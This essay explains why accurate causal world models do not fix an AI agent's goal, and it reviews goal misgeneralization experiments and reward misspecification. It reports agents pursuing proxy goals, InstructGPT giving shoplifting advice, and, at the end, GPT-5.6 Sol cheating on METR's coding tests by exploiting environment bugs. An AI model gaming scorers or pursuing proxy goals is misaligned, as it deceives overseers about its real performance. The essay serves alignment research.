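# Why causally correct world models leave an AI agent's goal underdetermined

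## What are a causal world model and an agent's goal?

A causal world model predicts what happens in an environment when someone intervenes, as well as which things tend to occur together. Even a perfect causal model doesn't determine an agent's goal, meaning what the agent will try to bring about, because two agents can agree on every fact about how the world works and aim at opposite outcomes. This matters in practice for artificial agents because designers rarely write a goal into a learning system directly. They reward its behaviour during training, and more than one goal may fit the rewards.

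*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows formally that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best way of acting for any objective defined over its variables. (The paper's main result is the converse, that an adaptable agent has a causal model.) This generality makes the model useful, but it also means the model cannot settle the agent's goal, since the same model would serve a quite different goal equally well.

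### Causes, mediators and common causes

Take a road beside a field with a sprinkler, an example from *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025). A weather sensor turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny. When it is cloudy, it rains. Either the rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is dangerous. A causal graph has one node for each of these variables and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

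- weather → sprinkler → wet road
- weather → rain → wet road
- wet road → danger

The sprinkler causes danger only by making the road wet, so the wet road is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph omits the wet road, the sprinkler becomes a direct cause of danger.

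The weather is a common cause of the sprinkler and the rain. In a record of the two, each would perfectly predict the absence of the other, yet neither affects the other. According to Reichenbach's common-cause principle, which *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) sets out, if two variables are statistically dependent, then either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. We cannot tell from the dependence alone which of these is true.

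An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines X and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, it deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

Suppose three days in ten are cloudy. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is cloudy, and therefore that it is raining and the road is wet, so P(wet | sprinkler = off) = 1. But someone who turns the sprinkler off learns nothing about the weather by doing so. The road will then be wet only on cloudy days, so P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.3.

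In the example, if nobody interferes, the road is wet every day whatever the weather, so the state of the sprinkler and the state of the road are uncorrelated. But the sprinkler is what wets the road on seven days in ten. No record of the sprinkler and the road, however long, would reveal this. Someone could discover it by turning the sprinkler off on a sunny day and seeing that the road stays dry.

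Most real cases involve chance as well. Richens and Everitt work with causal Bayesian networks, which attach to each variable a probability distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. To predict the result of an intervention, one drops the factor for the variable set by hand and keeps the rest. With the sprinkler off, what remains is

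P(weather) × P(rain | weather) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = off) × P(danger | wet).

A driver and a farmer could consult this same graph, agree on every number in it, and turn the tap in opposite directions.

### Policy, reward and regret

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes something and acts, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. The training algorithm uses these numbers to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected return of a policy π under a reward function R, written V^R(π), is the total reward that π collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

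*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The paper calls each maze layout a level. The training distribution sets how often each level appears while the agent learns, and the deployment distribution sets how often it appears afterwards. During training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.

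Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. For a policy π in a level θ,

regret = max over π′ of V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

A mouse that always takes the shortest way to the corner has no regret in a maze with the cheese in that corner. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, its regret may equal the full value of the cheese. But if only one training maze in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's average regret over training is at most a thousandth of that value, so the training algorithm gets very little signal for correcting this behavior.

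Richens and Everitt count changing the position of objects among their examples of interventions, so we can often write a move from training to deployment as do(cheese position = x). (Some shifts, such as those that change which variables exist, do not fit this form naturally.) A good causal world model lets the agent predict where each of its moves will lead after such an intervention, but it does not determine where the agent will try to go.

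### What counts as a goal

Here, "goal" means the objective that best explains an agent's behaviour across situations, rather than the reward function that the designers wrote or some representation inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This does not require an inner representation of the goal, or anything like a desire.

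Any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. A goal therefore helps explain an agent's behaviour only if it covers more than the cases used to infer it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran roughly this kind of test. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had met in training, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another using the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. In these simple mazes,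 attributing goals to the agents helped predict their choices, even though nothing in the training had required them to rank objects consistently.

Decision theory has an older version of the idea, Savage's representation theorem, which *General agents contain world models* (2025) recounts. Under the theorem, agents whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behave as if they maximized the expected value of a utility function relative to a world model. One can fit both the utility function and the world model to their choices. But the theorem assumes a very rich set of choices, and training presents the agent with only some of them, which limits the theorem's use for identifying the agent's goal.

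### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. A proxy goal is an outcome other than the intended one, but pursuing it earned about the same reward in training. For the mouse, the cheese is the intended goal and the corner is a proxy.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition with two conditions. The policy must collect low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must look more like that of an agent with some objective than like that of a "device", a policy that does not optimize anything. To compare the two hypotheses, one starts with prior weights η over possible reward functions and over possible devices, and computes how probable each hypothesis makes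 the observed trajectory τ:

- p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)
- p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The second condition holds if p_agent exceeds p_device on average. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which objective the agent appears to have. The posterior weight of an objective R is proportional to its likelihood p(τ | R) times its prior η(R).

The priors matter a good deal because they exclude reward functions tailored to odd behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation in a grid where every candidate objective was of the form "reach this square". The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that kept going to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck when its starting position changed. One can list every candidate in a grid, but Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments a useful prior is hard to define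 and the computation soon becomes intractable.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They count a system as able to perform a task if it would need only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to perform the task well. They call this account of ability provisional. Their definition also extends beyond reinforcement learning to any system that learns.

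The extra condition matters in cases such as one Langosco and colleagues mention, where an agent fails to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place and competently runs to the wrong spot. Their definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, but under the stricter definition it depends on whether brief tuning would get the agent to collect coins. If it would not, the failure is one of capability.

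The stricter definition is better for an argument about causal knowledge. If an agent could not have done what was intended, ignorance may explain its failure, so the case is not evidence that an agent can have correct causal knowledge and still pursue an unintended goal.

### Loss of ability and faulty rewards

One of the agents that Shah and colleagues describe shows the difference between losing an ability and misdirecting it. The agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it has to discover. In training, an expert partner often demonstrates the right order. When the experimenters turn the agent's view upside down, it loses the ability to act coherently and gets stuck near the edge of the map. When they leave the view alone and replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles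 as well as before, but it follows its partner from one penalty to the next and does worse than if it had stood still.

The reward in this case was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for visiting the right spheres, never for following anyone. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the reward itself favours unintended behaviour in situations that occur in training. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a human rater who scores a summary highly because it sounds credible, although it misses key points. A system that learns to write such summaries has learned the behaviour that the rater rewarded.

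Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The behaviour scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the goal misgeneralized.

Applying the test requires knowing what the raters would have rewarded, and sometimes nobody knows. InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that training contained few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

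### What "underdetermined" means

A goal is underdetermined by training when several goals fit all the training evidence equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely for a single level. A level fails to distinguish a proxy from the intended goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner of a maze, the mouse's rewards give no evidence against the goal of reaching the corner. A distinguishing situation is one in which the two goals require different actions, such as a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

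Some differences between goals never affect how an agent acts. If one reward function gives exactly twice as much reward as another for everything, both rank all policies the same way. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about inferring rewards from behaviour, distinguish such cases from those in which two reward functions agree on everything the agent has encountered but would diverge elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization requires this second kind of difference.

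The trained agent will still do something definite when the cheese moves. Its goal depends on its inductive bias and partly on chance, such as the random values from which training starts. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, the training method or earlier training makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit the data. Training on a million more mazes with the cheese in the corner might greatly improve the agent's model of walls and short cuts, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would still fit the data equally well.

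## Must a capable agent learn a causal world model?

If a capable agent is one that keeps choosing well however its environment changes, then it must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and Everitt proved this for agents that make a single decision, and later papers extended it to agents that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt also point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people sometimes credit with the same conclusion, shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that such a function may be trivial. The theorem's slogan, that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system, is stronger than what it proves.

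The newer theorems give much better support to the claim that ability requires causal knowledge. But they take the agent's goal as given, so they allow only limited conclusions about it.

### One decision and one utility

Richens and Everitt represent a decision problem with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with two special nodes, a decision D and a utility U. The agent chooses D, and U is a number that depends on D and on the state of the environment. The agent may observe some of the environment's variables before deciding.

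In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give a patient a painkiller. Two diseases, X and Y, affect how well the painkiller works, but the doctor cannot observe either of them. The utility is

U(d, x, y) = d × [s(x, y) − c],

where d is 1 if the doctor gives the painkiller and 0 if not, s(x, y) is the relief it brings, and c is its cost.

Suppose the doctor moves to a ward where an earlier treatment has cured every patient of X. This is a domain shift, a change to the environment that leaves the utility function unchanged. The theorems cover shifts made up of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, it might fix the variable, as do(X = 0) does, or move an object two squares to the left. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which carry out one intervention with probability q and another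 with probability 1 − q.

In the proof, an agent is a map from each shift σ to a policy π_σ. Letting the agent know what has changed makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced shifts can also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

### Three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents, which have an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. In almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and joint probability distribution over the ancestors of the utility, which are the variables from which a path of arrows leads to it. "Almost all" excludes problems with finely tuned numbers. For example, if a variable affects only how widely the utility varies and never its average, an optimal policy need not depend on that variable.

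Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes, as real agents do. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links, but every link it contains is real.

Conversely, by Theorem 3, the true causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function on its variables. After an intervention, one calculates the expected utility of each decision in the changed environment and picks the decision with the highest. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε.

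Together, Theorems 2 and 3 imply that low regret under all these shifts is equivalent to having an approximately correct causal model. Here, "having" a model means that someone who knew the agent's policy for every shift could work out the model. It does not follow that the agent stores a graph or reasons with one.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's best decision switches. In the doctor example, suppose the net benefit of the painkiller, s(x, y) − c, is −1 for a patient with neither disease, 1 for a patient with only Y, 2 for a patient with only X, and 3 for a patient with both. We want to find p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), the probability that a patient would have Y if someone eliminated X.

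1. Look at a ward where do(X = 0) holds. The average benefit of the painkiller is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. Suppose the doctor withholds the painkiller there, which means that the average benefit is negative.
2. Find another intervention for which the utility function alone shows that the opposite decision is best. Under do(X = 1, Y = 0), every patient gains 2 from the painkiller, so the doctor should give it.
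3. Mix the two, with do(X = 0) having probability q. The average benefit is now q(2p − 1) + 2(1 − q), which falls steadily as q rises. At some value of q the doctor switches from giving the painkiller to withholding it, and at that point the average benefit must be zero.
4. Solve for p, which gives p = 3/2 − 1/q. If the doctor switches at q = 10/13, or about 0.77, then p = 0.2.

Repeating the procedure with do(X = 1) gives the probability of Y in a ward where everyone has X. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.2, X must be a cause of Y. Setting Y and finding the probability of X tests whether Y causes X. One can therefore infer from the doctor's prescriptions how the two diseases affect each other, even though nobody has observed either disease.

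With more variables, one starts from the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. For each variable, one fixes all the others by intervention, so that it can depend only on its direct causes. Changing the others one at a time then shows which of them are direct causes.

Richens and Everitt tested a version of this algorithm on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, a randomly chosen arrow between them and a random utility function. They simulated an imperfect agent by having it choose at random whenever the worse of its two decisions stayed within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the original difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the algorithm found the right arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So an agent can make fairly large errors and still reveal causal structure through its choices, at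 least in an environment this small. But Richens and Everitt calculated these agents' policies rather than training them, so the simulation tests the algorithm but is not evidence that ordinary training produces such agents.

### What the proof needs

The theorems assume that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects the utility. The painkiller example satisfies this assumption, since the drug relieves symptoms without changing who has which disease. Most classification and prediction problems satisfy it too. A mouse navigating a maze violates it, because each move changes the mouse's position and therefore what it can reach next. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proofs, and later work supports this view.

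They also assume that no single decision is best in every state of the environment. If the painkiller always helped, a doctor could prescribe it to everyone without knowing anything about diseases.

The robustness requirement is harder to satisfy. The agent must do well after every local intervention on every environment variable, including those it cannot see, and any trained system is unlikely to do this in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions will have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how large a part.

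Finally, whoever recovers the model must know the utility function, which has to stay the same across shifts. In the example, we used it to choose the second intervention and to turn the switching point into a probability. Suppose instead that the benefit to a patient with only Y were 3 and that p were 0.1. The average benefit under do(X = 0) would still be −0.6, and the doctor would switch at the same value of q. An observer who sees only the switching point therefore can't distinguish a doctor who thinks Y is rare but cares a lot about treating its pain from one who thinks Y is more common and cares less. The observer could tell them apart by looking at wards where every patient has the same known diseases, but would then be learning the doctor's values from the doctor's choices, since a causal model of the diseases doesn't contain those values.

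### The same model for any objective

A saboteur in the hospital might have the utility function −U. In the ward where nobody has X, the saboteur would hand out the painkiller that the doctor withholds. But if we applied the recovery procedure to the saboteur's choices, using −U as the utility, we would get exactly the same graph and probabilities.

Richens and Everitt go further and conclude that once an agent has learned to pursue one objective under all local shifts, it has enough information to pursue any other objective defined on the same variables. They suggest this could explain how training on a narrow objective sometimes produces general competence. The result also means training could give an agent all the knowledge it needs to achieve the intended goal, and the agent could still use that knowledge to pursue a different one.

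Robustness does not settle an agent's goal either, because an agent has low regret only relative to some utility function. Suppose that a mouse does well after every change to its maze. (A maze strictly needs a version of the theorem for actions that affect the environment, which now exists.) If the mouse does well at getting cheese, its goal has not misgeneralized under those changes. But the theorem applies equally if the mouse does well at reaching the corner, in which case it has an excellent causal model of how to reach corners. To use the theorem, the designers must already know which of these goals the mouse has.

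A limit of Theorem 1 slightly weakens the argument that misdirected agents understand their environments. The theorem recovers only the ancestors of the utility that the agent actually pursues. The position of the cheese has no effect on whether a mouse reaches the corner, so a mouse that pursues the corner need not know what moves the cheese. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an agent with a proxy goal also understands the causes of the intended one. Showing that it does requires separate evidence, such as finding that brief tuning is enough to get the agent to do what the designers wanted.

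### Agents that act over many steps

Most agents that people worry about change their surroundings. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects how other people drive by taking up space in a lane. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in such cases too. They also give an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from these agents, which can use causal facts already known. The algorithm queries optimal policies, and a policy is optimal only relative to an objective, so the goal is still an input.

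In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and two co-authors keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching a certain state, reaching several states in order, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

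√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a transition happens half the time, and an agent's chance of success is guaranteed to be at least half the best possible. If this guarantee holds for goals of depth 101, the error in the agent's model of the transition probability is at most 0.1. At depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.01. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

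The proof again uses the agent's choices between alternatives. In the paper's example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot will attempt the repair only if it is at least about as likely to succeed as finding an engineer, so the robot's choice is evidence about the probabilities. The result depends on goals that take multiple actions to reach. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach with its next action, its policy gives no useful bound on these probabilities.

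In this theorem, the goal is one of the policy's inputs. The paper compares the result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem instead derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Nobody in this line of work claims to derive the goal from the world model alone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state or act partly at random, although the model recovered from an agent that randomizes is less accurate.

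Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that knows its goal but not which version of the environment it is in. Suppose two versions require different actions in the same state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent which does nearly as well as possible in both versions must arrive at that state with a different distribution of memories in each. Otherwise it would act the same way there in both versions and do badly in at least one.

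They tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent can see which arm it has to reach, but in one version of the grid the "up" and "down" controls are reversed. An agent without memory reached the correct arm only 19% of the time. It could have got 50% simply by committing to an arm, but it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. An agent with access to a short window of recent steps succeeded 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that received the version as an input always succeeded. (A recurrent agent with the same input managed only 78%, so some of the failures reflect difficulties in training and not a lack of information.)

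Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from the agents' internal states. When the agents first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicates the version. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, its accuracy was at least 97%. They also prove that, under further assumptions, one can recover the local effects of actions from an agent's memory. For one of the recurrent agents, a decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

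The goal is again an input, and the reward rule is the same in both versions. The agent has to learn how its controls work, but not which arm it should try to reach.

### Could training fail to produce a causal model?

According to all these theorems, an agent that adapts well enough has a causal model, but it doesn't follow that any particular way of training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data leave that model unidentified.

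There is a serious argument that much of modern training may leave systems causally confused, that is, mistaken about which parts of the environment cause which, because large language models learn mostly by predicting a fixed body of data. Suppose that on sunny days everyone wears shorts and buys ice cream, while on cloudy days half of them wear shorts and nobody buys ice cream. In a city where 80% of days are sunny, a person in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. In a city where only 20% of days are sunny, the probability is about 0.33. A system that sees clothes and purchases, but neither the weather nor the city, will learn an average of the two. With equal data from both cities, this average is about 0.67, which is wrong in both, and more of the same data will not improve it. If the system is then put in charge of selling ice cream, it may hand out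 shorts to increase sales, even though wearing shorts doesn't cause people to buy ice cream.

Richens and Everitt discuss a classifier that learns to predict a label from some features. The data alone do not show which causes the other, as is true of any two correlated variables. But the theorems imply that an agent that can adapt to every local shift must have this information, so no training method can guarantee such adaptability from these data alone.

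However, text contains a lot of explicit causal knowledge, and learning it helps a system predict text well. Most people know that the moon causes tides without having done an experiment to show it. A large network might also infer the hidden variable from other clues, such as sunscreen sales, but it may be unable to check the inference without experiments or further information. Reinforcement learning goes beyond passive observation because, as Yamin and colleagues note, an agent's action is itself an intervention. Whether this removes the confusion depends on how much the agent can vary. Further training in a narrow setting may teach it only the correlations that hold there.

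Richens and Everitt also point to a network, similar to a language model, that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the range of its training data. This looks a lot like a causal model learned from static data. But Othello is a much easier case than sunshine and ice cream, because its rules are simple and fixed and the moves played so far determine the whole board.

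If the sceptics are right about some system, its failures in new situations may be due to ignorance. Better causal knowledge should then correct a system that aims to sell ice cream but hands out shorts because it mistakenly believes they increase sales. But suppose training rewarded sales in a place where shorts and ice cream always went together, and the system came to pursue getting people to wear shorts. If it then learns how the weather affects what people wear, it will get better at achieving that goal.

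## Do agents really keep their abilities and lose the goal?

They do in simple games, where researchers can produce the effect reliably. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning in 2022, and language models have since shown similar behaviour. It is much less clear what any of these agents understood about their environments.

### Coins, cheese and keys

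Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, an arcade-style collection that generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. Their agents were neural networks that took only screen pixels as input and had no memory of earlier steps. Training typically ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns anything. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way through the levels competently, but it usually went past the coin and carried on to the end. (Adding some levels with the coin elsewhere to the training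 made this much rarer.)

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it must have collected most of its coins by accident. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

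Reaching the right-hand end of a level was a real cause of reward in training. If someone had picked up the agent and put it down there, it would have touched the coin and received 10 points. But this was true only while the coin was at the end. After do(coin position = middle), putting the agent at the end would earn it nothing.

The agent's two parts, an actor and a critic, learned different proxies. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin did not significantly change them. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just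 before the wall, where the coin used to be, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The actor's proxy was moving right, while the critic's was being at the wall. Moving right caused reward in training because it took the agent to the coin. The wall was only correlated with reward, since removing it and leaving the coin in place would not have changed the reward. A single agent learned both proxies from the same levels and rewards.

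The first maze experiment, in which a mouse was trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner, gave the same result. Going to the corner was again a real cause of reward, but only because the cheese was there.

In the second maze experiment, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not use location as a proxy for it. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Later work has examined this preference for colour over shape in more detail.

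Whether colour was a cause of reward depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to collect lines, colour was a non-causal correlate, because painting the line red would have left the reward unchanged. If they wanted it to collect yellow things, the agent did what they intended when it chose the gem. Every training maze was compatible with both goals, so calling that choice a failure requires knowing what the designers wanted, which the training reward did not specify.

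Keys and Chests is the clearest case of a proxy that really caused reward. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward, so a maze with K keys and C chests yields at most min(K, C) rewards. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, a sixth key would let the agent open a sixth chest and earn one more reward. At test, the ratio was reversed. With ten keys and five chests, a sixth key is useless, and fetching it delays the reward from the chests.

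The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it may have learned this goal partly because keys appeared more often than opened chests, which made them easier to learn from. Keys were useful in training, so no correlation had misled the agent about their usefulness, but it kept collecting them after the extra ones had stopped being useful.

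### Shields and needless questions

Shah and colleagues found something similar in Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. An apple earns a point, and being caught by a monster loses one. If a monster catches an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear and the agent loses nothing. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

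One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When these agents ran for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes.

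Shields were a real cause of reward in training, because giving the agent a shield would have saved it a point the next time a monster caught it. Shah and colleagues also point out that training contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, since the agent sometimes ate apples and got points for them, but never got points for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in the short episodes, so training put little pressure on it to learn the difference.

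Their other case involves a language model and no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer that evaluates an expression once it has the values of all the variables. The prompt included ten worked examples with expressions such as x + y − 3. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the computer requested both values before giving the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user told it that 6 was 6.

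The behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Since nobody rewarded Gopher for its answers, we can't strictly ask whether questions caused reward. But in the worked examples, asking a question helped produce a correct answer because it supplied a missing number. No number was missing from 6 + 2, and Gopher could clearly add the two numbers, since the user's reply gave it no new information.

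Non-causal correlates are easier to find in the image classifiers that Shah and colleagues collected from earlier research. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Putting a ruler next to a harmless mole doesn't make it malignant, so a system that understood the causes of malignancy would have reason to ignore rulers. An agent in Keys and Chests would have no such reason to ignore keys while chests were plentiful.

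### What did the agents know?

None of these experiments established that an agent had a correct causal world model, and some of the results suggest that the agents lacked one. The CoinRun critic did not predict more reward when a coin was in view, which it should have done if it represented the coin as the source of reward. The agent in Keys and Chests occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. An accurate model of the game would represent those keys as already collected.

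The agents visibly kept the ability to get around, avoid dangers and pick things up. But the argument about causal knowledge requires an agent that also understands what produces the reward.

The agent that follows its partner from one coloured sphere to the next comes closer. It received its own past reward as one of its observations, so it had evidence that following a misleading partner was lowering its reward. But we do not know whether the network had learned to treat a negative reward as a sign that it should stop following.

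The experiments also don't show how often goals misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to demonstrate the effect, but other researchers had built the partner-following agent for a different purpose.

### Does behaviour show a goal?

One might also doubt whether these agents had goals at all. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives could explain their agents' behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall wall that faced left, so they tested it with a wall it could walk through. They also say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

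Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, goes further and calls the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. The review draws on the literature and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. All the examples it found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in the real world. Hadshar also argues that researchers could not know what goal, if any, a system had learned, because they could observe only its behaviour. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper on Monster Gridworld and Gopher, similarly suggested in one of the interviews that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

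Another objection is that a wrong goal often makes a system look incompetent. A classifier that relies on rulers to identify malignant lesions, for example, will do badly on more varied pictures. If goals and abilities usually fail together, developers will notice and probably won't deploy the worst systems.

Hadshar also replies to the objection about inner goals. If a capable system behaves as though its goal has misgeneralized, it is functionally misaligned, whether or not anything inside it matches our description of a goal. For example, if an agent fetches keys instead of opening chests, the user's chests stay closed whether the agent wants keys or just has a strong habit of fetching them.

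This reply seems right about the harm, but it's still hard to predict what the agent will do next. "Move right" and "go to the wall" predicted the same behaviour in every ordinary level, and their predictions differed only when the agent could walk through the wall. Brown and Young tested their agents on many pairs of objects, but for most of the 2022 examples we have only one kind of test, so we can describe the goal only roughly.

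The objection that goal misgeneralization appears only in demonstrations would need better evidence from systems people actually use. Since 2023, some of the most relevant evidence has come from language-model agents.

### Agents that pursue the score

A language-model agent often works on tasks that an automatic scorer will mark. Doing the task properly is usually the best way to get a good mark. But if the scorer has a bug or the task is impossible, pursuing a good mark requires different actions from pursuing the task.

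In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

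The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. If they counted as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and METR does not consider any of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports making no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

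The model remained highly capable while doing something other than what the tasks required, but this doesn't show that its goal had misgeneralized. After METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so we don't know whether the model could have completed them honestly. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and its tests focused on capability, not alignment. Most importantly, the post doesn't establish what the model's training had rewarded. If scorers in training sometimes accepted cheating, then training rewarded it, and reward misspecification explains the behaviour as well as goal misgeneralization does.

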